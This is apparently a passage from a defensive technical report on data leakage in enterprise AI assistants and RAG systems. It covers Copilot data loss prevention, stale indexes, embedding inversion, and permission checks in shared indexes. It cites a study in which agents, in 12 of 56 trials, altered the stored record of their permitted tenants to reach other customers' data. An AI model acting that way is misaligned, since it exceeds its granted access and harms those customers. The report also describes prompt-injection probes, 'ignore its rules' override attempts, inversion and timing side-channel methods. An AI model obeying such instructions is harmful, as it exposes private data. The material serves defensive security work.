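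Microsoft's April 2026 documentation describes some gaps that are part of the design. The email rule covers only messages sent since 1 January 2025 and excludes calendar invitations. A change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. Copilot does not check files that users upload with a question, so an employee can bypass the rule, deliberately or not, by dragging a confidential document into the chat window.

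A sensitivity label can include a setting that blocks content analysis. Since October 2026 this setting has covered all content analysis features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and it applies automatically to existing labels, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). The content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's documentation as quoted by Bertram. In a test by the website Practical 365, however, Copilot Chat cited a document with this setting but could not summarise it. Administrators would be unwise to rely on this protection, because Microsoft does not promise it.

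Since August 2026, a newer control has let administrators exclude external or untrusted emails from Copilot's sources, according to Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. Excluding them reduces the risk of hidden instructions, such as those in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. The setting is off by default, which is reasonable because many employees need answers about what customers and suppliers have written to them.

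### What an excluded file still reveals

Even when a DLP rule works, Copilot may disclose that a file exists. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an early test in which the answers contained no trace of excluded documents. Microsoft advertised in 2025 that the rule could prevent Copilot from "even mentioning" labelled files. According to its later documentation, however, Copilot can still list a file among the citations, although it does not use the content.

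Some file titles reveal confidential information by themselves. Anyone who sees "Closure of the Leeds factory, draft announcement" in a list of citations has learned the main fact. Copilot shows the title only to people with permission to open the file, but this doesn't help if that permission was granted by mistake. Authors can avoid the problem with neutral titles, though these make the file harder to find for the people who should read it.

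Concealing that a protected file exists can also mislead users. Suppose a manager asks whether any customer is suing the company, and a DLP rule blocks Copilot from using the only relevant file. If Copilot replies that it found nothing, the manager may wrongly conclude that there is no lawsuit.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows a more discreet notice, which tells the user that organisational policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. Administrators can now add a link to their own explanation. A notice that omits the file's title seems the best compromise for most files, because the user learns that the answer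 is incomplete and can ask a colleague.

### Labels on the files that Copilot writes

Copilot also writes reports and presentations, which can expose confidential content to people who cannot open the originals. A new file therefore needs its own label. Copilot in Word has copied the label of a source file to a new draft since early 2024. Since the release of 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates from a conversation also inherit a label. If the sources have different labels, the new file gets the one with the highest priority, which is usually the most restrictive.

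Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tried this with invented documents about a company takeover. Copilot turned a conversation labeled "Highly Confidential" into a Word report, and the report carried the same label although Kusenberg had not asked for one. Copilot also wrote in the chat that the report had kept its classification. Kusenberg does not count this message as evidence because the model generated it, and relies instead on the label Word displays for the file.

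New text inherits its label from its sources, regardless of what the text itself contains. A staff newsletter that takes one harmless date from a highly confidential plan inherits the plan's label and any encryption that comes with it, so some employees may be unable to open the newsletter. The author can replace the label, but people who often have to correct labels may start to do so without much thought. A report based on an unlabelled salary spreadsheet inherits no label, even if it includes the salaries.

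Label inheritance can also fail because, according to Microsoft, a file cannot inherit a label that administrators have not made available to the user. Copilot then notifies the user, who has to choose a label before sharing the file. Inheritance does not restrict what Copilot reads, so it would not have stopped the summaries of January 2026.

### Sensitive files without a label

Most of these controls depend on labels, and older files often have none. A new policy can add a default label to files that were in a document library before it had a default label and have not been touched since. Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, welcomes the policy but notes that each organisation can have only one, covering at most ten sites.

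Microsoft plans to rely less on labels. A new DLP control would keep unlabelled files and emails that Microsoft's software has classified as sensitive out of answers from Cowork, Copilot's agent for longer tasks. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for both the preview and the general release. Microsoft has also announced a preview that scans attachments. Until it arrives, uploaded and linked files remain unchecked, according to Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026).

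Such classification works best on content with a recognisable form, such as credit card or passport numbers. The memo about extra parental leave contains nothing of the kind, only a sentence that managers don't want to share. Organisations can define further types of sensitive information, but they have to anticipate them. A broader definition would also exclude more harmless files.

Microsoft is also changing its built-in detectors, and Information security and compliance advises administrators to retest their rules, because better precision may still create unexpected blocks or gaps. The Project Bunny email is a good model for such a test. Confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, which Office 365 for IT Pros considers easy to check. An administrator can put an invented secret in every folder and storage location a rule should cover, ask Copilot about each one, and repeat the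 questions after every update.

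## Indexing: misread, outdated and recoverable documents

A company's assistant searches an index, which is a changed copy of the original documents, so it can give wrong answers even if the company has set every permission and label correctly. Text can go missing or change while the software makes the copy. When somebody edits or deletes an original, the index keeps the old content until the next update. An attacker can also turn the embeddings in the index back into text, at least in part.

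### Misread pages

Many documents reach the index as scans or PDF files. A scan is only a picture, and a PDF may store its words out of reading order. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the page into plain text, and some tools also try to reproduce tables, formulas and charts. If OCR misreads "8 weeks" as "3 weeks", the employee gets a wrong answer even when the retriever finds the right passage and the model quotes it faithfully.

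Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, measured how much such errors reduce the performance of RAG systems. They collected 1,261 documents with 8,561 pages from seven fields: textbooks, law, finance, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administration. Experts corrected a transcript of every page. A language model wrote questions about the content, and 8,498 of them passed the quality checks. The researchers ran the same RAG systems on the corrected transcripts and on the output of six OCR tools.

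With the corrected transcripts, the systems scored 70.0 out of 100 for retrieving the necessary text and 36.1 for their final answers. With transcripts from the best tool, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images as well as text, the retrieval score fell to 59.2 and the answer score fell by 14 per cent to 31.1. The systems used small language models and gave them only two passages per question, which helps explain why scores were low even with the corrected transcripts. Newer OCR tools may lower the scores less.

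The losses depended heavily on the content of the page. On questions about charts, the OCR tool MinerU scored 9.3, compared with 32.9 for the corrected transcripts. Qwen2.5-VL did better on charts, at 19.0, but did worse than MinerU at rejoining paragraphs that the layout had split, scoring 8.8 to MinerU's 17.8. A firm that indexes annual reports might therefore choose a different tool than a newspaper archive would.

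To find out which errors do the most damage, Zhang and colleagues also introduced errors on purpose. They distorted page images, for example with watermarks, so that the OCR tools misread words. Severe misreadings cut performance nearly in half for most of the retrievers and models. Both keyword search and embedding search, which matches text by meaning, suffered. In a second test, the researchers changed only the formatting, for example by adding layout commands. This mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts, with losses of up to 12.7 per cent in retrieval and 9.1 per cent in answers.

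The usual measure of OCR quality, which counts the characters that differ from the true text, is a poor guide to how much OCR errors harm retrieval. MinerU's transcripts were closer to the true text than Marker's, yet retrieval scored 50.1 with MinerU and 56.6 with Marker. Operators learn more by asking the finished system questions with known answers, including some about tables and bad scans.

Another option is to compute embeddings from page images instead of a transcript. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) compares this approach with OCR on documents of varying quality. Supporters of image embeddings claim that they work better on poor scans, but a model still has to read the figures off the page before it can answer.

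### A rule without its exception

Even a perfect transcript can mislead once the software has cut it up. Suppose an office lease contains these two clauses:

- 12.1 The tenant may end this lease by giving three months' written notice.
- 12.2 Clause 12.1 does not apply during the first two years.

The software splits the lease every 300 words, which puts the rule in clause 12.1 (words 281 to 292) in the first passage and the exception in clause 12.2 (words 321 to 330) in the second. A tenant who moved in last year asks, "Can we leave the lease early?" The first passage matches the question well. The exception mentions neither leases nor notice, so the second passage may rank too low to reach the model, which would then answer that three months' notice is enough.

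With an overlap of 60 words, the second passage would start at word 241 and contain both clauses. This overlap keeps together any text up to 60 words long, but it doesn't help if the exception is in an appendix twenty pages later. For documents with numbered clauses, the software can store the clause numbers with each passage. When it retrieves clause 12.1, it can also fetch every passage that refers to that clause. This lengthens the context and works only where the author used explicit references.

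### Old and new versions side by side

An accurate copy of a document can still be out of date. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia to measure the damage this causes. They compared monthly copies, starting in June 2024, to find sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. The collection contains 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests.

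In one test, each model received three passages, one containing the current answer and two that were irrelevant. The researchers then replaced one of the irrelevant passages with an outdated one.

| Model | Correct answers, without and with the outdated passage | Wrong answers, without and with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% → 81% | 4% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% → 67% | 5% → 19% |
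| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% → 54% | 4% → 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no definite answer. The errors occurred even though the researchers had given the models the current date, labelled every passage with the date it was last changed and instructed the models to prefer the newest information. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated passages, but usually expressed uncertainty when it returned nothing relevant. All three models date from 2024, and the largest performed best, so current models may do better.

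The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect depended on the model. Putting the newest passage first raised the share of correct answers to 88 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B but lowered it to 41 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. An operator who changes the model therefore has to test the order again.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried ranking older documents lower in the search results. Without this adjustment, an outdated document appeared among the top five results for 88 per cent of questions, and a current one for 87 per cent. The adjustment reduced the share for outdated documents to 50 per cent, but it also reduced the share for current ones to 70 per cent. The outdated texts in this test were earlier versions of the same articles, so they were nearly identical to the current ones. The researchers acknowledge that real collections are more varied, which could make the problem easier or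 harder.

### Versions, expiry dates and deletion

It is safer to settle which version is in force before the search starts. In a system with versioning, every document has a permanent identifier, and every version has a number, a start date and, once it is superseded, an end date. When the personnel office publishes a new parental leave policy in 2026, the software enters an end date for the 2022 policy and leaves it out of ordinary searches. Someone who asks how much leave they were entitled to in 2024 can still get the old rule. This works only if the personnel office declares that the new document replaces the old one. If it uploads the new policy under another name without doing so, the software will treat both as current.

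A document's last-modified date is a poor substitute for the date it took effect. If someone corrects a typo in the 2022 policy, it becomes the most recently modified document in the folder.

Expiry dates suit documents such as price lists, which go out of date even if nobody publishes a replacement. The search stops using the document on a set day unless its owner renews it. If the owner forgets, a document that is still valid disappears from the answers, so the software should send a reminder before that day.

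Deleting a document is difficult because indexing makes many copies of its content. A ten-page report may become thirty passages, each with its own embedding. Some systems also cache recent search results and answers, storing them temporarily to avoid repeating the work. Others store summaries that a model has written in advance. To delete the report, the software has to remove the passages and embeddings, clear the cached answers that used them, and rewrite any summary that drew on the report. It can find all of these only if each one records its source documents.

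*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how long deleted content stayed available in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers deleted documents, or removed information from them, and repeated the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept using the deleted content for an average of 42 to 183 seconds, depending on the test. When a whole document was deleted, an answer could still include a link to it, but the link no longer worked, so the reader could not check the source. The researchers attributed the delay to Copilot updating its index only at intervals.

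If somebody mistakenly shares a salary list with the whole company and withdraws it a few minutes later, a colleague who asks Copilot about salaries in the meantime may see the figures.

These measurements describe Copilot in 2024 and may not match its present behaviour. Changes to data loss prevention rules still take four hours to reach Copilot, but the delay for a deleted document may be much shorter.

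### Turning embeddings back into text

In an embedding inversion attack, someone who has obtained embeddings, for example from a stolen backup, reconstructs the text behind them. Researchers have shown since 2023 that this is possible. Some organisations overlook the risk because a list of numbers looks anonymous, so they keep embeddings after deleting the text or protect them less strictly.

The best-known method, vec2text, guesses the text and then repeatedly corrects the guess. The attacker first trains a model on millions of public texts and their embeddings to guess a text from its embedding. The software then computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one. A second model uses the difference to revise the guess, and the cycle repeats until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

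According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), attacks of this kind require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. If the model is a commercial service, anyone can get access by becoming a customer. A newer method, Zero2Text, needs no prior training because an ordinary language model proposes candidate sentences.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report the newest recovery rates in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, published in November. They applied vec2text to two commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters and spacing, they recovered exactly 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts, 24.5 per cent of general prompts and 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The corresponding rates for Mistral's model were 31.6, 18.5 and 9.9 per cent.

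The original vec2text study of 2023 had recovered 92 per cent of its short texts in its best setting. The comparison does not show that modern embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction. Their health-related prompts were questions and requests on medical subjects, not patient records, and standard phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which many criminals could afford, and the attacker can reuse the trained models on any embeddings from the same source.

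### Embeddings that outlast their documents

Inversion also makes incomplete deletion more serious. Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, mark an entry as deleted without removing it, because removing it would mean repairing the links that the search follows from one embedding to the next.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into three such systems and deleted 500 of them. In ChromaDB, ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file, almost unchanged. The FAISS index type they tested has no delete function. Weaviate's file format prevented the same extraction, but its data on disk grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there.

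The researchers then applied vec2text to the deleted embeddings. The Wikipedia texts were up to 512 characters long, far longer than those of Elaasar and Lopes, and the reconstructions shared little of the original wording but still contained personal details. In a test on 98 biographies of living people, the attack recovered 25.5 per cent of personal names and 46.4 per cent of places. On real intensive care notes, it recovered almost nothing at first, because the attack model had not learned clinical language. Results improved after further training on medical texts, so a backup stolen in five years may reveal more than it would today.

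Rebuilding the index without the deleted entries removes them from the live system but not from earlier copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's embeddings when that user asks for deletion, then destroying the key. In their tests, this reduced recovery to zero. The method cannot protect embeddings copied before encryption, and it fails if the key survives on disk, which can happen when a database only marks the key as deleted.

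The researchers argue that marking entries as deleted may breach the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This is their own reading of the law and is not based on a regulator's decision about embeddings.

### Protecting embeddings in use

Destroying the key doesn't work for a document people still need to find, because the search has to compare its embedding with the question. A common defence is to add a small amount of random noise to each number in the embedding. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, found that this works only against an attacker who ignores the noise. They scored how closely the words in the reconstructed text matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The ordinary attack scored 0.87 without noise and 0.50 with it. When they first trained a model to estimate and remove the noise, the score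 rose to 0.77, although the attack never had access to clean embeddings.

More noise gives more protection but makes search less accurate. In one test by Chakraborttii and colleagues, noise that cut the similarity between reconstructions and originals by more than half also lowered recall@10 to 55.8 per cent. They also tested a secret rotation of all the embeddings, which hampered the attack, but the server has to store the rotation, and an intruder who finds it can undo it.

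In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write several questions that each document could answer. The database stores the embeddings of these questions instead of the document's own, so an attacker who inverts them gets only the questions. Search quality stayed close to that of an unprotected system, while attackers recovered 12 per cent fewer words on average than with earlier defences. The gain is modest, and the questions can still reveal sensitive facts, such as the dismissal in "Why did the company dismiss its finance director?"

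European data protection law treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Given these recovery rates, an organisation cannot assume that embeddings of texts about identifiable people meet that standard. Elaasar and Lopes recommend the same access controls and retention periods for embeddings as for the source text, which is sensible even where the measured rates are low. A hospital that must destroy a patient's letters after ten years should destroy the letters' embeddings at the same time.

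Organisations can also remove names before indexing, so that the embeddings do not contain them. But the search sometimes needs personal information to find the right passage, as Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG. For example, a doctor who searches for a patient by name would get no results.

### The record behind each passage

Most of these remedies depend on information that the passage's own text does not contain. The software therefore has to store a record with every passage, and copy it to the embedding and to anything else it derives from the passage. For the current parental leave policy, the record might look like this:

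| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Parental leave policy, page 3, section 2 | Lets readers check the original page and lets the software find every copy when it deletes the document |
| Owner | Head of personnel | Names the person who confirms, renews or withdraws the document |
| Version | 4, replaces version 3 of 2022 | Keeps the superseded rule out of ordinary searches |
| Date | In force from 1 January 2026, review due 1 January 2027 | Shows when the rule applies and when somebody has to check it |
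| Permissions | All staff | Determines who may receive the passage |
| Last synchronisation | 5 December 2026, 08:00 | Shows how old the copy is |

The time of the last synchronisation is easy to overlook because users see no sign that an update has failed. The assistant keeps answering from the old copy, with working links and no error message. Operators can set an alarm for passages that the software has not checked against their source in the past day, or in the past hour if the content is sensitive.

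Permissions go out of date just as text does. If a manager loses access to a folder at noon but the software last copied the permissions at eight in the morning, the index still lists the manager as an authorised reader. The software can recheck permissions with the source system before it releases a passage, which slows down the answer but applies the current permissions.

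## Searching an index shared by several customers: where the permission check goes

Suppose an accounting firm keeps the documents of 100 small companies in one index. Each company is a tenant, meaning a customer or department whose data share a system with other tenants' data. An employee of one tenant, a bakery, asks the assistant when the bakery's lease ends. Nearly every company has a lease, so the best match for the question may be the lease of the florist next door.

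Better search would not prevent this. Keyword search, embeddings and rerankers all order passages by how well they fit the question, and the florist's lease fits whoever is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. To close it, they require every passage to be both relevant and permitted. For a question *q* from a user *u*, the system may use only the passages in the set

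$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

*D* is the corpus, *θ* is the minimum relevance, and *P* is the access policy. The florist's lease is relevant enough, but the policy does not let the bakery's employee read it. The formula does not specify when the software should check the policy, and the timing affects security and answer quality.

### Three tenants and 300 probes

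Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat created 100 documents for each of three invented tenants whose subjects partly overlapped: finance, engineering and legal. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Another 90 probes contained injected instructions, for example to treat the user as having a more powerful role.

The researchers ran these probes in four configurations: with the permission check on or off, and with the sequence of searches and model calls run either in the user's own software (the client) or on the server. Without the check, 98 to 100 per cent of the 300 probes returned at least one passage from another tenant. With it, none did.

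The probes asked for other tenants' documents in a small collection that contained them, so a search without the permission check was almost certain to return some. The leak rate without the check is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary questions leak. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, 52 per cent of unchecked queries leaked. The absence of leaks with the check is more informative, although 300 probes can miss a rare fault.

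Without the check, 72 of the 90 injection probes leaked data when the client ran the steps, and 56 did when the server ran them. These leaks happened because the ordinary search returned passages on relevance alone, not because of the injected instructions. With the check, none of the 90 leaked. An injected instruction may still change what the model writes, but the model cannot disclose a passage that the check kept out of its context.

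The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server, which confirms who the user is, took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's collection took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. The language model took three to seven seconds, so users would not notice the difference. However, the authentication server was a simple stand-in, and a company's real one may respond more slowly.

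### Why the check has to run on the server

The check stopped every leak on both the client and the server, but on the client it works only if the user's software calls the checked search, and someone could alter that software to call an unchecked one. If the server runs all the steps, the user controls only the question. In the experiment, running everything on the server added about three seconds per answer, and at high load the server handled roughly half as many requests. Arceo and Narsing accept client-side control where the operator trusts every tenant.

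A server-side check can still fail if the model chooses whose data to fetch. Many tools take the tenant's name as an input and check that the user is allowed to see that tenant's data. Suppose a manager of several hotels asks an agent about bookings at one of them, and a guest's message contains a hidden instruction to fetch another hotel's bookings. The check lets the request through because the manager is allowed to see both hotels' data.

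*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that take the tenant's name as an input, using eight model configurations. In 41 trials, the agent had a plausible pretext for looking at another tenant's data. It tried to in 26, and the tool returned the data every time. The researchers then took the tenant's name from the user's login credential instead, so the agent could no longer ask for another tenant. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got around this by changing the stored record of which tenants they could access. The credential therefore needs a cryptographic signature that the agent cannot forge.

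Arceo and Narsing's guarantee also depends on the login service matching users to tenants correctly and on the ownership labels on documents never changing. It doesn't cover a compromised server, administrators with access to the infrastructure, timing attacks, or anything the model learned in training, which the model can repeat without any search.

### Before the search, after it, or in separate indexes

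The accounting firm could apply the bakery's permissions in three ways.

| Design | What the software does | What the database does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Opens the bakery's own index | Ranks the passages in that index | The best five |
| Pre-filtering | Sends the question together with the bakery's identity | Ranks only the bakery's passages in the shared index | The best five |
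| Post-filtering | Sends the question, then removes passages the bakery may not see | Ranks all tenants' passages and returns the best 25 | Up to five of those that remain |

Arceo and Narsing found in their tests that post-filtering leaked nothing but lost more of the permitted passages as the index grew. They fetched 25 passages to fill five places. Recall@5 fell from 1.000 with 100 passages in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000.

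The bakery's case shows why. Suppose it owns 1 per cent of the passages, and ownership has no effect on rank. The expected number of its passages among the 25 is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. The probability that there are none is

$$0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$$

For about 78 per cent of questions, the filter would therefore remove everything, and the assistant might tell the employee that it had found no lease. Fetching more passages helps, but for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one permitted passage, the software would need to fetch about 300, and for five, about 900. The permitted passages still might not include the lease.

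This calculation is too pessimistic if tenants write about different subjects, because a question about flour prices will mostly match the bakery's own documents. The calculation is more realistic for leases and payslips, which every tenant has. The measured decline also depends on the artificial data: recall fell to exactly a tenth when the index became ten times larger, and real documents are unlikely to produce so regular a decline.

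Post-filtering can also look better than it is. In one test, the check raised the share of returned passages that were relevant from 20.0 to 43.3 per cent, probably because it left fewer passages to count. A separate index for each tenant scored only 20.0 per cent on this measure, but it found all the relevant passages and ranked a relevant one first every time.

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, and report that these keep recall@5 at 1.000 at every size. Their software still checks the results afterwards, in case a forbidden passage gets through. For an officer who may see only the insurance claims in her own queue, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly uses pre-filtering followed by a post-filter, with a separate index for the most restricted documents.

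Separate indexes give the strongest isolation, but storage and administration grow with the number of tenants. A tax guide meant for all 100 companies would need 100 copies or a shared index of its own. The bakery also needs permission checks inside its own index, because not every employee is allowed to read the payroll.

### Before the model or after the answer

Post-filtering runs after the search but before the model reads anything. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), for example, describes a system that drops passages the user isn't allowed to see while it assembles the context.

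A filter on the finished answer tries to remove forbidden information after the model has read it, so it has to recognise that information even when the model has reworded it. If the florist's lease "terminates on 30 June 2027" and the model writes "the shop next door will be free next summer", a filter that looks for the wording of the lease will miss it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *Protection Is Not One Event*. Their filter removed short runs of words copied from protected documents, and it reduced the copying of longer passages to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from one model.

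The same confusion can affect statistics. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri in which post-filtering, or searching first and filtering the results afterwards, exposed unauthorised text for 86.1 per cent of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with the same method. Both results can be right if the 86.1 per cent includes passages that the search fetched and the filter then removed. The user does not see these passages, but they are a risk if the filter fails.

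### Letting the database add the condition

Programmers can forget to filter a query by tenant. Baig and colleagues point out that if each of *n* tools may query any of *m* tables, there are up to *n* × *m* places to forget the filter. With 20 tools and 30 tables, there are up to 600. A query without the filter returns results from every tenant and produces no error message.

With row-level security, the database itself adds the permission condition to every query. In a comparable design by Baig and colleagues, the application can read only protected views of the data. A query that tries to bypass them fails with an error.

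*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared a filter in the application with one in the PostgreSQL database, using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. When bugs were simulated in the application's filter, 2 of 1,000 queries leaked data, while none did with the database filter. The test shows that such bugs can leak data, but it doesn't measure how often programmers make them.

Liu and colleagues count this as evidence for row-level security, but the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print includes the tenant condition. A programmer could leave that condition out, whereas a row-level policy would apply anyway. The experiment better supports the point about speed. For searches restricted by tenant and category, the median time fell from 1.77 milliseconds with the split system to 0.46 milliseconds with the single database.

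### Clues from timing and ranking

A hidden passage can affect a search even if the database never returns it. Such effects are known as side channels. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) used them to reconstruct hidden records in PostgreSQL and recover approximate text in the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. Earlier attacks could only test whether a guessed value was present, and vendors had largely dismissed them.

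Row-level security is vulnerable because PostgreSQL may use post-filtering internally. To save time, it can look up the matching rows first and apply the permission rule to them afterwards. The total time is then roughly

$$t_{\text{total}} \approx t_{\text{search}} + t_{\text{check}}$$

The permission check takes longer as more rows match, including rows the user may not see. When two searches both return nothing, an attacker can therefore tell from the slower one that a hidden row matched. The attacker can then narrow the range of values step by step to find the exact value. PostgreSQL can apply the permission rule first, but then it often has to read the whole table.

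Search engines can leak information about one tenant's documents to another through their ranking scores. To give rare words more weight, the engine may count how often each word occurs across all tenants' documents. If the florist's files mention "insolvency", the word becomes slightly less rare, which changes the scores of the bakery's own documents. Someone at the bakery who can see those scores may infer that another tenant's files contain the word.

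These attacks require a valid account, some control over the queries, and access to precise response times or scores. A chat window that shows only a finished answer after several seconds should hide much of this information. A search tool that accepts detailed filters and returns scores gives an attacker more control and more information. Operators can limit the types of query and withhold the scores. Separate indexes offer stronger protection because a tenant's search never touches other tenants' passages or statistics.

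Some proposed systems add random noise to the relevance scores so that one account's searches reveal little about whether a particular document is in the index. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) shows that users of the same index can weaken this protection by pooling their results. The privacy loss, a measure of how much the searches reveal, grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so ten accounts together have about 3.2 times the loss the provider states for one.

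### Links that cross a boundary

Some systems turn documents into a graph that links the people, companies and places mentioned in them. The search first finds the entries that match the question, then retrieves information connected to them, as *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains.

Suppose the bakery and the florist rent from the same landlord. The search starts at the bakery's lease, which the employee may read, follows a link to the landlord, and continues to the florist's lease. If the software checks permissions only at the starting point, the florist's lease enters the context. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists a defence that checks permissions at every step.

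That defence needs accurate labels. According to Liu and colleagues, defences for graph retrieval remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. The graph may also contain a description of the landlord that the software compiled from both tenants' leases. Neither tenant should see all of it, so the software needs to write a separate description for each tenant.

### When a permission ends

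If the bakery dismisses its bookkeeper, how soon the bookkeeper loses access depends partly on what the index stores. Some systems attach a list of permitted people to each passage, so the software has to update every passage that lists the bookkeeper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes this weakness of metadata filters. If the passages name only a group, such as "bakery accounts", an administrator can remove the bookkeeper from the group and leave the passages unchanged.

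The search must still use current group membership. In Baig and colleagues' design, the signed credential lists the user's groups. If credentials last an hour and the software does not cancel them early, a bookkeeper who logged in just before noon could search until almost one o'clock, even if removed from the group at noon. Rechecking membership at every search avoids this delay, and the 14 milliseconds measured by Arceo and Narsing suggest that the added time would be acceptable in most systems.

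An open conversation leaves another gap. If the bookkeeper retrieved the payroll at 11:55, its text may still be in the model's context at 12:05, and the model can use it to answer a follow-up question without a new search. Arceo and Narsing therefore call for authorisation at every turn. The software also has to remove passages the user is no longer allowed to read, so it needs a record of which passages each conversation contains.

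Storing text and permissions in one database lets the software update both at once. When Budigi and Sirigiri simulated two separate stores, one lagged behind the other by an average of 3.54 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the delay when updates run every few hours. Neither they nor Arceo and Narsing tested what happens when a user loses access. An operator can test this by withdrawing a test account's permission and repeating a question until the answer changes, as RoyChowdhury and colleagues did with deleted documents.

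### Permissions built into embeddings

Some researchers have tried to make the search itself separate permitted passages from forbidden ones. A trusted server applies a secret transformation to the embeddings of each group's documents, and the same transformation to questions from that group's authorised users. Passages from the user's group then lie closer to the question than passages from other groups.

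Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, explain one version that adds extra numbers to each embedding as a marker for its group. The markers have length *M* and are at right angles to each other. If *c* is the original cosine similarity between a question and a passage, and *c′* is the similarity after any rotation of the embeddings, the scores become

$$s_{\text{same}} = \frac{c + M^2}{1 + M^2}, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = \frac{c'}{1 + M^2}$$

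The lowest possible score within the group is (*M*² − 1)/(1 + *M*²), and the highest possible score outside it is 1/(1 + *M*²). Every permitted passage therefore ranks above every forbidden one if *M*² is greater than 2. With *M*² = 3, permitted passages score at least 0.5 and forbidden ones at most 0.25. The software should also set a minimum score. Otherwise, a search for five passages in a group that has only three would also return two forbidden ones.

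Nouyep and colleagues tested published designs on medical documents under nine access policies. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86 per cent of returned passages were forbidden. With the transformations, the search returned no forbidden passages and found as many relevant ones as it did with a perfect pre-filter.

But the transformations did not keep the embeddings secret. With 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings, an attacker could recover other originals well enough to reproduce at least 80 per cent of the search results. Recovered embeddings can reveal some of the text behind them. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also forge questions that retrieved another group's passages.

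These attacks assume the attacker has pairs from the target group, perhaps through an accomplice at the cloud provider, and can send a forged question directly to the database. In one design, a single pair from the target group was enough, because the attacker could learn the rest from an account in another group. The cloud provider could also sort the stored embeddings by group almost perfectly without pairs. This would reveal, for example, how many passages belong to a confidential takeover project.

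Nouyep and colleagues suggest that a trusted server authenticate each question before it reaches the database. That would stop forged questions, but it also means the operator cannot rely on the transformation alone to control access.

### Teaching the model to respect permissions

Another approach gives the model the text and controls what it writes. This is most useful when the user may read only part of a passage. For example, a patient's record may contain a diagnosis, a home address and an invoice, but the hospital's accountant should see only the invoice. A filter that admits or rejects whole passages either discloses too much or leaves the accountant without an answer.

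Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *PERMIT*, using records from a medical administration system. They found that stating a user's permission level shifts the model's internal calculations in a few consistent directions. A small trained add-on shifts those calculations in the direction that matches the current user's permission level. Training changes only the add-on, which increases the model's parameter count by less than 0.002 per cent.

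| Answers that disclosed restricted information | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the instructions | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Add-on (better of two versions) | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The answers still contained most of the permitted information. When users told the Llama model to treat them as administrators or to ignore its rules, leakage was 1.0 per cent with the add-on and 14.0 per cent with written rules alone.

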